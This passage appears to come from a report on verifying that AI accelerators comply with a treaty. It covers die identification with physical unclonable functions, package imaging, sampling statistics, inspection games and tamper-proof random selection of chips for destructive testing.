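An inspector who has approved a die before bonding needs to know that the same die is in the package. One approach is to have the dies identify each other. *AuthenTree* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) proposes giving each die an identity from a physical unclonable function (PUF), which relies on tiny manufacturing differences that are hard to copy. Each die hashes its identity, and several trusted dies check the hash jointly, so that no single one determines the result or has access to the secret identity. If a check fails, the system repeats it with other dies and routes to find out whether the fault is in the die or the wiring.

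In tests on five multi-die designs, AuthenTree took less than a microsecond and added as little as 0.48% to the area. Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman (2026) later proposed InterPUF, which bases the identity on delays in the interposer's own wiring and adds 0.23%. Both methods assume that someone recorded the right identities. A producer that did the recording itself could have registered substitute dies, so the inspector should read each identity while testing the separate dies and keep the list. AuthenTree also doesn't check for trojans, so a die with a bypass would pass if its identity was on the list.

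Deric and Holcomb, in *Know Time to Die*, tested a way for one die to check its neighbour even if the neighbour has no PUF of its own. The receiving die shifts its clock in small steps to measure when each signal arrives through the interposer. The delays depend on random variations in both dies and the wiring. They tried this on dozens of FPGAs, mostly in Amazon's data centres, using 144 measuring cells on each. Repeat readings from the same device differed by 68.3 picoseconds on average, compared with 847.7 for readings from different devices. The largest difference within a device was 124 picoseconds, far below the smallest difference between devices, which was 686.

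An inspector could use this like a seal. The receiving die would record the delays just after assembly, with the inspector present, and measure them again in a data centre to show whether anyone had replaced the neighbouring die. This could not reveal a substitution made before the first reading. Deric and Holcomb also estimated that a probe touching an interposer wire would slow the signal by about 4%, enough to detect, but they didn't test this.

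*ChipletQuake*, which senses changes in neighbouring dies through their shared power wiring, has been tried on a wider range of alterations. The tests used 32 monitoring blocks on one die of an AMD FPGA that has three programmable dies on an interposer. Each block can draw current in pulses at a chosen frequency and measure the resulting voltage changes. Altering a neighbouring circuit changes the response slightly, even if that circuit is idle. *ChipletQuake* compares the readings with earlier ones using a t-test, which measures whether two sets of data differ by more than chance, and treats scores above 4.5 as a sign of alteration.

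The method distinguished an encryption circuit with a trojan from the same circuit without it, using 500 recordings of each. When the researchers measured the genuine circuit again, the score stayed below the threshold. The method also detected a circuit that they had rerouted two dies away.

The interposer test is weaker evidence because the researchers didn't alter an interposer. They compared a design that used 129 of its wires with one that used 133, and found a difference. They could also reconfigure the same FPGA for each comparison, so random variation between packages didn't affect the results. An inspector comparing one accelerator with another would face that variation, and might do better to compare each package with its own earlier readings.

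### Looking inside the finished package

Imaging a whole package shows how the producer put it together but very little of the circuitry on its dies:

| Method | Smallest clear detail | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scan on a production line | 14–21 µm | A missing memory stack or different solder bumps | Interposer wiring |
| Finer laboratory X-ray scan | 1.4–2.1 µm | Changes to small bumps and the vias through the silicon | The finest wiring and all transistors |
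| Acoustic microscopy | Roughly 10–20 µm | Gaps, or signs that someone reopened a bond | A well-bonded substitute |
| Cross-section under an electron microscope | A few nanometres | Every layer along the cut | Everything away from the cut |

The X-ray figures come from *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (Yahyaei, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The paper recommends that features be two to three times larger than the scanner's resolution, because a defect is usually only a fraction of the feature's size. Its simulated production-line scanner has a resolution of about 7 micrometres, partly because a large package needs room to rotate and so can't sit close to the X-ray source. The team also scanned a real package, Nvidia's older P100, at 0.7 micrometres. The scan showed the solder bumps and the vias through the interposer, but not the interposer's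 wiring just below the smallest bumps.

The NIST laboratory instrument produces finer X-ray images but covers far too little material to search a package. Woychik and colleagues say X-ray scans of buried copper become slow and limited by radiation dose as features approach a micrometre. A substitute die with the same pads would look the same as the original in a package scan at any of these production or laboratory settings.

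Acoustic microscopy sends ultrasound into the package, usually through water, and records the echoes. An air gap reflects nearly all the sound, so gaps and loose layers stand out. At 200 megahertz, the waves are 7.5 micrometres long in water, so details much smaller than 10 micrometres blur together. Woychik and colleagues call acoustic microscopy the main tool for finding voids in bonded dies, but say that noise and weak contrast limit it where the connections are very close together. *Frequency domain laser ultrasound microscopy for nanometric layer thickness imaging* (2025) describes a finer, laser-based method. It could detect a 1-nanometre difference in height and resolve details about a micrometre wide, but the test samples were radio-frequency resonators, which are much simpler than a stack of dies.

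Cross-sectioning destroys the package but is a good way to look for extra wires in an interposer. Any wire that runs directly from one die to the next must pass under the gap between them. If a laboratory cuts along the gap, the exposed edge shows the end of every such wire, and software can count them. Deric and Holcomb report that one of Intel's silicon bridges carries 256 wires per millimetre of die edge and that the design could reach 1,024. A 25-millimetre edge would therefore have between 6,400 and 25,600 wires to compare with the reference design. The cut should extend to the edges of the package and through the board beneath the interposer, in case a wire takes a longer route.

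A newer method could show where current flows without cutting anything. In *Quantum Diamond Microscopy for Non-Destructive Failure Analysis* (2025), Bisgin, Garsi and colleagues used a diamond sensor to map the magnetic fields from currents in iPhone chip packages, and located a short circuit in a component on the back. An inspector could look for current in places where the layout has no wire, though this method would miss a bypass that carried no current during the test.

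### Sampling dies and keeping records

A package can contain compute dies from several lots, fabric dies from others and memory from a different company. Taking one package from every assembly lot therefore doesn't guarantee that the inspector sees every lot of fabric dies. The inspector should choose from the lots of each type of die. If the dies are already bonded, the inspector should use the assembly records to find packages that contain dies from those lots.

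The way a producer distributes altered dies also matters. Suppose the feature is on the compute dies and 1% of them are non-compliant. In a run of a million MI455X-type packages, that is 80,000 dies. If the plant mixed them in at random, the share of packages with at least one would be

1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 7.7%

But most of those accelerators would have only one unrestricted compute die out of eight. A cheating producer would do better to put all 80,000 altered dies into 10,000 packages, which would make those accelerators fully usable without a licence. Only 1% of packages would then be non-compliant, so a random sample of packages would be much less likely to include one. Sampling dies before they are packaged avoids this problem, because a randomly chosen die has a 1% chance of being altered however the producer later packages it. This works only if the producer presents all its dies for sampling.

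The records have to link each die's inspection to its final position. For every position in a package, they should give the die's type, producer, mask revision, lot, wafer, coordinates on the wafer and fuse settings, along with the identity the inspector read. The interposer needs an entry too. Memory stacks arrive already bonded, so the memory maker has to supply the same information about the logic die at the base. The machine that places dies for bonding should log each die when picking it up, because its contacts can't be seen after that.

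A serial number stored in fuses is not enough to identify a die, because a producer can write the same number into a substitute. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (Raj, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a physically unclonable function (PUF) based on small differences between memory cells, which uses six gates per bit. A 128-bit identity would take 768 gates, plus circuits to read it and correct errors. An outside registry stores the identities and tracks each chip through its life. For a treaty, the inspector should hold a separate copy of the registry and reread a sample of identities after assembly.

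The totals also have to balance. If the plant reports that bonding ruined 1% of eight million compute dies, those 80,000 dies are exactly enough to hide the substitution in those 10,000 packages. The producer could fit non-compliant dies and record the approved ones they replaced as broken. The inspector should ask to see the broken dies, count them, and read the identities of any that still work.

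## How many chips to inspect

Once the records account for every chip, the inspector can choose some at random to take apart. Taking them all apart would leave nothing to use, so the inspector has to accept some chance of failing to detect cheating. The sample size depends mainly on how large a chance is acceptable and how many non-compliant chips it would take to do harm.

### The chance of missing every altered chip

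Suppose a production run of N chips contains D non-compliant ones. An inspector picks n chips at random and takes them apart. Assume for now that the inspector recognises every non-compliant chip among them.

The first non-compliant chip has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, so it escapes with a probability of 1 − n/N. If it escapes, the other N − 1 chips still include all n of the inspector's choices, so the second escapes with a probability of 1 − n/(N − 1). Continuing to the last one gives

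chance of missing all D = (1 − n/N) × (1 − n/(N − 1)) × … × (1 − n/(N − D + 1))

This is the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, for the case of no hits. The detection probability is one minus this figure.

The product has D terms that are nearly equal. Replacing each denominator with their average, N − (D − 1)/2, turns the product into a single term raised to the power D. If b is the accepted chance of missing them all, solving for n gives

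n = (1 − b^(1/D)) × (N − (D − 1)/2)

If 10,000 of a million chips are non-compliant and the accepted chance of missing them all is 5%, the first bracket is 0.00029953 and the second is 995,000.5. Their product is 298.03, which rounds up to 299 chips to inspect.

| Non-compliant chips in a run of 1,000,000 | Chips to inspect for 95% detection | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 299 | 0.03% |
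| 1,000 | 2,990 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 29,500 | 3% |
| 10 | 259,000 | 26% |
| 1 | 950,000 | 95% |

Nuclear inspectors have used this approximation for decades. It appears in a statistics manual from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 1982), the body that checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that in the cases the agency deals with, an exact calculation would never reduce the number of items to inspect by more than three.

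Sampling can find widespread cheating at low cost, but it is impractical for finding a handful of altered chips. Wu, Ganesan and colleagues (2015) reached the same conclusion about hardware trojans in *TPAD*. They estimated that a laboratory would have to destroy 58% of a batch of 10,000 chips to have a 99% chance of finding at least one of five altered chips (the formula gives 60%). They concluded that so few altered chips call for tests that leave the chip intact.

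The required sample size hardly depends on the size of the run if the non-compliant share stays the same. At a share of 1%, the inspector needs 258 chips from a run of 1,000, 294 from a run of 10,000, and 299 from a run of a million or a hundred million. Each randomly chosen chip has a 1% chance of being non-compliant, however many others the factory made. In *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, Wendelberger checked this for stores of nuclear material at Los Alamos. With a 3% share of defective items, the sample was 99 for both 15,000 and ten million items.

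A treaty is more likely to set its limit as a fixed number of chips, though, and then the size of the run does matter. Suppose 10,000 unrestricted chips would be dangerous. That is 1% of a run of one million but only 0.5% of a run of two million, so the larger run requires doubling the sample to 598 chips. Runs that large are realistic, since Chinese customers had ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200 accelerators by the end of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

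### Tests that miss some changes

A real test sometimes fails to flag a non-compliant chip. If its sensitivity is s, a non-compliant chip's chance of being both chosen and flagged falls from n/N to s × n/N, so the sample has to grow by a factor of about 1/s. Vets face the same problem when they test a herd for disease. The US Department of Agriculture's animal health service uses a version of the formula that allows for it, set out in APHIS's *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*:

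n = (1 − b^(1/D)) × (N − (sD − 1)/2) ÷ s

If the test has a sensitivity of 90%, the inspector needs 332 chips instead of 299. At 70%, the share of planted changes that Puschner and colleagues found on their 28-nanometre chip, the inspector needs 427. Testing more chips can therefore make up for a moderately unreliable test when many chips are non-compliant, but low sensitivity is a bigger problem when few are. If only one chip is non-compliant, a test with 90% sensitivity can't give a 95% chance of detection even if the inspector tests the whole run.

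This calculation assumes that the test misses non-compliant chips by chance. If a speck of dust hid the altered gate on one chip, the gate will probably be visible on the next, and a second test of the same chip might also catch it. Two independent tests that each catch 90% of non-compliant chips would together miss 1% of them.

But a test can also miss a certain kind of change every time. Images of the layer that contains the logic cells can't show an extra wire four layers above it, no matter how many images the laboratory takes. Suppose a test always catches nine kinds of change but never catches a tenth. Its average sensitivity is 90%, but repeating it won't catch the tenth kind, and a producer who knows about the gap will choose that kind. The test's sensitivity to that producer's change is zero, so it would find nothing even if the laboratory inspected all million chips.

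For two tests, the combined sensitivity is

1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) − c

where c is the covariance, a measure of how far the tests tend to succeed and fail on the same chips. For two 90% tests, c can be anywhere from zero, which gives 99%, to 0.09, which gives 90%, no better than one test. A sample-size tool for animal diseases, epiR's *epi.ssdetect*, asks for this covariance and uses zero if the user doesn't know it. An inspector facing a cheat should assume something worse. It would be better to combine tests that fail for different reasons, such as imaging and scan patterns, and to estimate the sensitivity separately for each kind of change.

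### Wafers and lots

A wafer holds about 60 large dies and a lot has 25 wafers, so each lot yields about 1,500 chips and the run has about 667 lots. Foundries usually set up their machines for a whole lot, so a changed mask or process step would tend to affect 1,500 chips at once. A producer who wanted 10,000 non-compliant chips would need to alter seven lots.

Clustering makes no difference to a simple random sample, because nothing in the derivation depends on where the non-compliant chips came from. It matters a great deal if the inspector saves effort by taking many chips from a few lots. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives a standard correction for surveys of this kind, the design effect:

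1 + (m − 1) × ρ

m is the number of chips inspected from each lot, and ρ measures how alike chips in the same lot are. If lots are either wholly altered or wholly genuine, ρ is 1. Inspecting 25 chips from each of 12 lots then gives a design effect of 25, so the 300 chips provide only as much information as 12 chips sampled independently.

The inspector can instead turn clustering to advantage by taking one randomly chosen chip from every lot. Statisticians call this stratified sampling, and Stevenson notes that it works best when members of a group resemble one another and the groups differ. With a perfect test, the plans compare as follows:

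| Plan | Chips | Seven lots altered | One lot altered | 10,000 altered chips scattered at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 chips from each of 12 lots | 300 | 12% | 2% | 95% |
| Random sample of the run | 299 | 96% | 36% | 95% |
| Larger random sample | 667 | 99.9% | 63% | 99.9% |
| One chip from every lot | 667 | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |

A random sample would need 1,994 chips to have a 95% chance of finding a single altered lot. Inspecting one chip from every lot is certain to find it and takes a third as many chips.

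A producer who expected this plan might alter only one of the 25 wafers in a lot. Making 10,000 altered chips this way would take 167 wafers. If each came from a different lot, the inspector would have a 4% chance of picking an altered chip from each of those lots, and a 99.9% chance of picking at least one overall. If the producer has mislabelled which lots the chips came from, the inspector is no longer guaranteed to catch a fully altered lot, but picking a chip at random from each labelled lot is still about as good as a random sample of 667 chips. A producer who altered only a few wafers would probably escape detection. Sixteen altered wafers, each from a different lot, would yield 960 chips, and the inspector would miss them all 52% of the time. To be sure of catching even one altered wafer, the inspector would need a chip from every wafer, or 16,700 in all.

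The foundry would find it harder to scatter altered chips at random, because it exposes whole wafers with the same mask. But it wouldn't have to keep track of which chips it had altered, because a later attack could activate all of them automatically, as *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* points out.

Dividing a run among several factories doesn't weaken the sample either. Suppose one factory makes 600,000 chips and another 400,000. The inspector works out how many chips each factory's sample would need if all 10,000 non-compliant chips were there, which comes to about 180 and 120. If the producer puts 70% of them in the first factory and 30% in the second, the chance of missing them all is about

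0.05^0.7 × 0.05^0.3 = 0.05

as before. The IAEA manual demonstrates this with a uranium plant that sorts its material into seven groups. For three different ways of dividing the missing uranium among the groups, the chance of overlooking it was between 4.3% and 4.9%, against a target of 5%.

### What a clean sample proves

If all 299 chips match the reference, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the run is non-compliant, provided the test can see the kind of change in question. A quick way to work this out for any sample is the rule of three. When n chips produce no failures, the upper limit on the non-compliant share, with 95% confidence, is about

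3 ÷ n

If n randomly chosen chips all pass inspection, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of chips lacking the feature is about 3 ÷ n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. For a sample of 100, the limit is 3%, or 30,000 chips in a run of a million. If the inspection detects a missing feature only with probability s, the limit rises to 3 ÷ (s × n).

Even if every chip in a sample passes, the upper limit on the share of chips lacking the feature is never zero. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* makes the same point about livestock, where absolute proof of freedom from infection would require a perfect test of every animal. A clean sample also provides no evidence about chips that the producer never presented, or about a bypass in the reference design.

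It is easy to misread the 95%. It is the chance that the sample would expose a producer who had made 10,000 non-compliant chips. The inspector usually wants to know something else, which is how likely it is that the producer has cheated, given that the sample was clean. That also depends on how suspicious the inspector was beforehand. If p is the earlier probability of cheating on this scale, Bayes' rule gives

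probability after a clean sample = 0.05p ÷ (0.05p + 1 − p)

An inspector who initially put the probability of cheating at 10% should now put it at 0.6%. An initial estimate of 50% should fall to 4.8%, and one of 90% should fall only to 31%. epiR does the same two calculations for animal diseases, giving the chance of detection and the probability that a population is disease-free.

The same sample is much weaker evidence against cheating on a smaller scale. If the producer altered 1,000 chips, a sample of 299 would miss them all 74% of the time, so an inspector who initially thought there was a 50% chance of such cheating should still think there is a 43% chance after finding no altered chips.

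Another Bayesian approach assumes at the start that every non-compliant share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If all n inspected chips are compliant, it gives an upper limit of about 3 ÷ (n + 1), nearly the same as the rule of three. The assumption is reasonable for an unfamiliar manufacturing fault but not for a deliberate cheat, who would know the sample size and choose a share small enough to probably escape detection.

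### False alarms

The calculation so far assumes that genuine chips always pass. Suppose the laboratory wrongly flags 1% of genuine chips, and the run fails if any of the 299 inspected chips is flagged. An honest producer would then pass only 5% of the time. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per chip, the chance of passing would be 74%, and with 0.01% it would be 97%.

Factories that buy parts in bulk deal with this through acceptance sampling, in which the buyer accepts a delivery if the number of failures in a sample is no higher than a fixed limit, the acceptance number. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020) provides plans for isolated lots, arranged by limiting quality, the level of defects that a plan should rarely let through. Raising the acceptance number makes the plan fairer to an honest producer but requires a larger sample:

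| Failures allowed | Chips needed to catch a 1% non-compliant share | Honest producer's chance of passing at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

PNNL's *Design Acceptance Sampling*, guidance from a US national laboratory, designs such a plan by starting with an acceptance number of zero and raising it until some sample size keeps both kinds of error within their limits.

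A poor test can require many more samples. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* considers a tapeworm test that wrongly flags 4% of healthy subjects. It calculates that a region with no disease would pass only 8.7% of the time with 100 samples. Raising that to 93.2% took 7,500 samples and a plan that allowed 325 positives.

Acceptance numbers are also a poor fit for a treaty. A buyer of screws can tolerate a few bad ones because every honest manufacturer makes some. A hidden circuit that accepts a second public key doesn't arise by accident, so one confirmed example should fail the run. The IAEA manual also allows no defects in the sample, because this minimizes the amount of inspection.

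The inspector can keep this rule by re-examining each flagged chip before judging it non-compliant. APHIS assumes no false positives in its formula because it expects laboratories to confirm each positive result with further tests. The two sides would also have to agree that an ordinary manufacturing defect, such as one dead security block among 10,000, doesn't make a chip non-compliant.

Retesting flagged chips to confirm the result lowers sensitivity, as APHIS warns, because the second test will sometimes miss a real alteration. If the first test flags 95% of non-compliant chips and the second confirms 95% of those, the overall sensitivity is about 90%. The inspector should use that figure to calculate the sample size.

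### How many chips could do harm

The most important number in the formula is D, and it can't be calculated from statistics alone. The IAEA manual derives it from the quantity of material that would matter. In one example, the quantity to detect is 1,500 kilograms of uranium and each container holds 20 kilograms, so D is 75 containers. At a plant with 12,000 containers, inspectors would then need to sample 470.

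For AI chips, the equivalent quantity is computation. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, works out how many chips a forbidden training run would need:

D = operations in the training run ÷ (operations per chip per day × days available)

Shavit assumes that an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second without pause. Ten H100s would then take a year to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and a training run about 400 times larger would need 4,030 H100s for a year. An inspector would need a sample of 742 chips from a batch of a million to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 4,030 non-compliant chips. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they achieved 40% of their full speed, the larger training run would need about 10,000 of them, which is the number Petrie wants to guard against.

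Faster chips require a larger sample. If a new accelerator were ten times as fast as an H100, 403 of them could do the same work, and the sample would rise to about 7,400. Shavit also expects more powerful chips and more efficient algorithms to increase the number of inspections needed to enforce a fixed limit on capability. An owner willing to wait two years could use half as many chips. Running a finished model can take far fewer chips than training one, so if a treaty had to prevent even ten chips from running a dangerous model, the inspector would have to destroy a quarter of the production run.

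A producer could also spread the cheating over several years. Suppose it makes a million chips a year and alters 2,000 of them. A yearly sample of 299 has only a 45% chance of catching it in any one year, but about a 95% chance over five years, by which time it would have 10,000 altered chips. The inspector's overall chance is no worse than if the producer had altered all 10,000 in one year, but some of the chips may have been in use for years before the discovery. If 2,000 altered chips could already do harm, the yearly sample should be about 1,500, which gives about a 95% chance of catching the cheating within a single year.

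### The price of the destroyed chips

Nvidia publishes no list prices for data-centre chips. Morgan Stanley estimates that Nvidia plans to charge $55,000 for each Rubin accelerator in large orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. IntuitionLabs' *NVIDIA H100 Price 2026* (2025, updated October 2026) reports quotes of $27,000 to $40,000 for the older H100.

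At $55,000 each, a million chips would sell for $55 billion. Destroying 299 of them would cost $16.4 million, and destroying one from each of 667 lots would cost $37 million. Destroying 2,990 would cost $164 million, 29,500 would cost $1.6 billion, and 259,000 would cost $14 billion. The laboratory's work would cost extra. Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026) reports that Nvidia has told customers that systems shipped from early 2027 will cost over 15% more, so the cost of destroying chips will probably rise.

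Destroying dies before packaging would be much cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* that logic accounts for less than 15% of the cost of making a B200, an accelerator from the generation before Rubin. That is under $960 per accelerator, so replacing the logic for 299 accelerators would cost less than $290,000, and for 29,500 less than $29 million. The producer would lose more if dies were its bottleneck, because each destroyed die would mean a lost sale, but it might lose no sales if the bottleneck were memory or packaging. The inspector would still have to destroy some finished packages to look for substituted dies and altered wiring between dies.

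Tests that leave the chip usable can cover far larger samples. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could read logs from 232,000 chips a year and check the chips for tampering. An inspector could also run the licence tests on every accelerator and photograph 29,500 of them in infrared before the heat sinks go on. If 100 chips had a large unlicensed block of multipliers, this would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, provided the photographs reliably showed the block. Finding a bypass of a few hundred gates would still require destroying chips to examine them under an electron microscope, so the chance of catching one would depend on how many chips could be destroyed.

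## Choosing chips when the producer may cheat

A sample of 299 chips gives a 95% chance of detection only if the producer can't influence which chips the inspector takes. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, RAND mathematician Dresher (1962) warned that a state might tamper with the items available for sampling to make a violation harder to detect. Dresher considered an inspector who could examine only a fixed number of items, such as products coming off a military assembly line, and treated the problem as a game, in which each side chooses what suits it best and expects the other to do the same.

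### When cheating stops paying

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, sets out the payoffs for a state under an arms treaty. A state that complies gains and loses nothing. A state that cheats gains g if the inspector misses it and loses L if the inspector catches it, where L covers sanctions and any other punishment. If the detection probability is P, cheating brings an average of

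(1 − P) × g − P × L

This is negative, so cheating doesn't pay, when

P > g ÷ (g + L)

Suppose a producer would gain $1 billion by cheating successfully and lose $4 billion if caught. Cheating would lose money on average if the chance of detection were above 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. If 10,000 chips in a run of a million were non-compliant, the inspector could exceed that threshold with a random sample of 23 chips.

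A state might value the gain far more highly, perhaps because it expects unrestricted AI chips to decide a war:

| Gain from cheating, compared with the loss | Detection probability needed | Chips to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter as large | 20% | 23 |
| Equal | 50% | 69 |
| 19 times as large | 95% | 299 |
| 99 times as large | 99% | 459 |
| 999 times as large | 99.9% | 688 |

Once the gain is much larger than the loss, another tenfold increase in the gain adds only about 230 chips to the sample. But these figures assume that the laboratory recognises every non-compliant chip. If there is a 2% chance that the state has found a kind of change the laboratory can't detect, the detection probability can't exceed 98%. A state whose gain is more than 49 times its loss will then cheat however many chips the inspector takes.

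Weak enforcement has a similar effect. If treaty members punish only half the violations that inspectors prove, and the state otherwise keeps its gain, the detection probability required to deter it doubles. A state that a 20% chance of detection would have deterred now requires 40%, and even certain detection will not deter a state that already required 50%.

A company that cheats for money is easier to deter, even from altering a single chip. If each unrestricted chip is worth an extra $55,000 to its producer, a penalty of $184 million would make altering one unprofitable on average, even though a sample of 299 has only a 0.03% chance of including that chip. Altering more chips would be even less profitable, because the chance of getting caught also rises.

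Avenhaus also considers false alarms, which make compliance less attractive because an honest state may face an accusation anyway. If the chance of a false alarm is α and each one costs the state F, the threshold rises to (g + αF) ÷ (g + L). In the billion-dollar example, a 5% chance of a false alarm that costs $2 billion would raise the threshold from 20% to 22%.

### Why the inspector randomises

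In Dresher's best-known version of the game, the inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods in which the other side could cheat. The other side can count the inspections, and the inspector can detect cheating only in a period with an inspection.

Suppose an inspector can visit a factory in only one quarter each year. If the visit always came in spring, the producer would cheat in summer. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a formula for the best random schedule. If the producer would gain as much from cheating undetected as it would lose from being caught, the inspector should visit in the first quarter with probability 1/5. If no visit has happened yet, the probability should be 1/4 in the second quarter, 1/3 in the third and 1 in the fourth. Overall, each of the first three quarters has a 20% chance of a visit, and the fourth has a 40% chance.

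The last quarter can have a higher chance of inspection without wasting effort on the others, because a producer who waits may see the inspection happen and can then cheat safely for the rest of the year. With this schedule, cheating in any of the first three quarters brings the same average gain, 0.6g.

An altered chip stays altered, so the inspector can avoid this problem by keeping chips from every quarter in sealed storage and choosing which to inspect after the year ends. That way, the producer can't learn partway through the year that the inspections have been used up.

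Random inspections must also be hard for the people being inspected to anticipate. Avenhaus discusses a 1997 complaint by Munich's treasurer that the city's ticket inspectors recovered only about half their cost. One reason was that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone's ticket.

The inspector can sample every run instead of choosing at random which runs to inspect. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* analyses an inspector who divides effort between two parties. The inspector should spread the effort if each extra unit adds less to the detection probability than the one before, and concentrate it on one randomly chosen party if each extra unit adds more. When sampling chips, each extra chip adds less, so the inspector should spread the sampling across runs. Taking 23 chips from every run would give a 20% detection probability.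 Taking 299 chips from a randomly chosen 21% of runs would give the same probability but destroy an average of 63 chips per run. Concentrating might make sense if each inspection had a large fixed cost, such as setting up a laboratory.

### The advantage of announcing the plan

The inspector usually does better by announcing the inspection plan than by keeping it secret. Suppose the inspector decides privately, for each run, whether to destroy 299 chips worth $16.4 million. If the producer is honest, the inspector would rather skip the inspection. If the inspector skips it, the producer would rather cheat, and if the producer cheats, the inspector would rather inspect. No fixed pair of choices is stable, so both sides end up choosing at random.

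In that equilibrium, the producer cheats just often enough to make inspection worth its cost. If catching a cheat is worth $1 billion to the inspector and the sample has a 95% chance of detecting cheating when it occurs, the producer cheats on about 1.7% of runs.

Now suppose the inspector publicly commits to inspecting 22% of runs. The detection probability is just under 21%, which exceeds the producer's 20% threshold, so the producer's best choice is to comply every time. The inspector announces the inspection rate but not which runs or chips will be selected.

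Game theorists call this inspector leadership. Von Stengel, extending work by Michael Maschler, shows that under such a commitment the other side complies as long as inspections remain. Avenhaus and Okada reach a similar conclusion for inspections with false alarms in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (1992), under what they call reasonable assumptions.

The producer must believe that the inspector will actually carry out the inspections. An inspector who is confident that the producer will comply has a reason to skip the expensive laboratory work, and a producer who expects this has a reason to cheat. The treaty should therefore fund the inspections in advance and let both sides watch the random draw of chips.

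### How nuclear inspectors choose their samples

The IAEA begins with the significant quantity, roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. It is the size of violation that sampling has to detect, as 10,000 chips is for accelerators.

The IAEA's usual verification levels are 20%, 50% and 90%. If the tests recognised every defect, a 20% level would deter a state only if its loss from being caught were more than four times its gain from cheating undetected. A 90% level would deter a state whose gain was up to nine times its loss.

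How quickly inspectors detect cheating matters as well as how likely they are to detect it. A state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, but would need 3 to 12 months with low-enriched uranium. In an earlier glossary, the IAEA set goals of detecting a sudden diversion within one month for unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. It allowed longer for states it had already found to have no undeclared nuclear activities.

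A state could empty a few containers or take a little from many. The IAEA distinguishes gross defects, where most of the material is missing, from partial defects and from bias defects, where only a small fraction is missing. Suppose a store has 1,000 cans that each hold 2 kilograms of plutonium, and the inspector wants a 90% chance of detecting the theft of 8 kilograms:

| How the state takes 8 kg | Cans affected | Cans to test | Test needed |
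|---|---|---|---|
| Empties whole cans | 4 | 438 | A quick radiation check |
| Takes 10% from each can | 40 | 56 | A more careful measurement |
| Takes 1% from each can | 400 | 6 | Precise weighing and chemical analysis |

A precise test also reveals an empty can, so the inspector doesn't need three separate samples. Of 438 cans, 6 get the precise test, 50 get the careful measurement and 382 get the quick check. The IAEA calls this a nested plan.

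### Where the comparison with uranium fails

For chips, licence tests and infrared photographs could serve as the quick checks, but a nested plan fails when the change is small. A state that takes only 1% of the plutonium from each can has to tamper with hundreds of cans to collect enough, so six precise tests are enough to catch it. A bypass of 200 gates changes only about one part in 100 million of an accelerator but frees all its computing power. The producer therefore doesn't have to alter more chips when the change is tiny, and the electron microscope has to examine the full sample of 299.

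Any competent laboratory can measure how much plutonium is in a can without relying on the state's description of plutonium. Chip inspectors, however, can learn little from an image of a chip without a reference design to compare it with. If that design contains a bypass, every correctly made chip will contain it too, and the comparison won't reveal it.

Altered chips also need no conversion, so a customer can use them on arrival. If the inspector held all chips for 30 days during laboratory testing, a producer making a million a year would have about 82,000 in storage, worth $4.5 billion at $55,000 each. A treaty could instead let the producer ship the chips and require it to recall them after a bad result. That would be reasonable if the main concern were a training run lasting many months, but riskier if a few days' use could do harm.

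### A draw that the producer can't steer

The producer should first declare every finished chip in a list that gives its serial number, lot, wafer and recorded identity, and put all the chips in sealed storage. It should give the inspector a hash of the list so that neither side can edit it later. The IAEA follows a similar sequence at nuclear fuel factories, where operators submit "mailbox declarations" in near real time and inspectors then arrive at random times with little notice.

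Nobody should generate the random number that selects the chips until after the declaration. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, workshop notes on the forum of the blockchain research company Flashbots, suggests using a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers whose origin anyone can check. The participants wanted buyers to trust a chip without relying on its manufacturer's honesty, and they assumed that testing would destroy the chip.

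A published formula would turn the beacon's number into a list of chips, perhaps one from each lot, so anyone could confirm the selection. The beacon's number must not depend on anything the producer can vary, such as the order of the serial numbers. A sample of 299 has a 5% chance of missing all 10,000 altered chips, so a producer who could secretly try 100 orderings would have a 99% chance of finding one that missed them all.

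If the two sides don't trust any outside randomness beacon, each could choose a secret number and give the other its hash. They would then reveal both numbers and add them. The total is unpredictable as long as one side chose its number at random. A side that foresaw an unwelcome result might refuse to reveal its number, so the treaty should treat a refusal as a failed inspection.

Inspectors should collect the selected chips immediately and check their identities before sealing them. The IAEA uses passive seals with unique markings and electronic seals that log each opening. It examines the container as well as the seal because someone could cut through the side. A missing chip should count against the producer until it is found. If 1% of the run is altered, a sample of 299 will include about three altered chips on average, so a producer might remove all the evidence by claiming that three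 chips were lost or broken.

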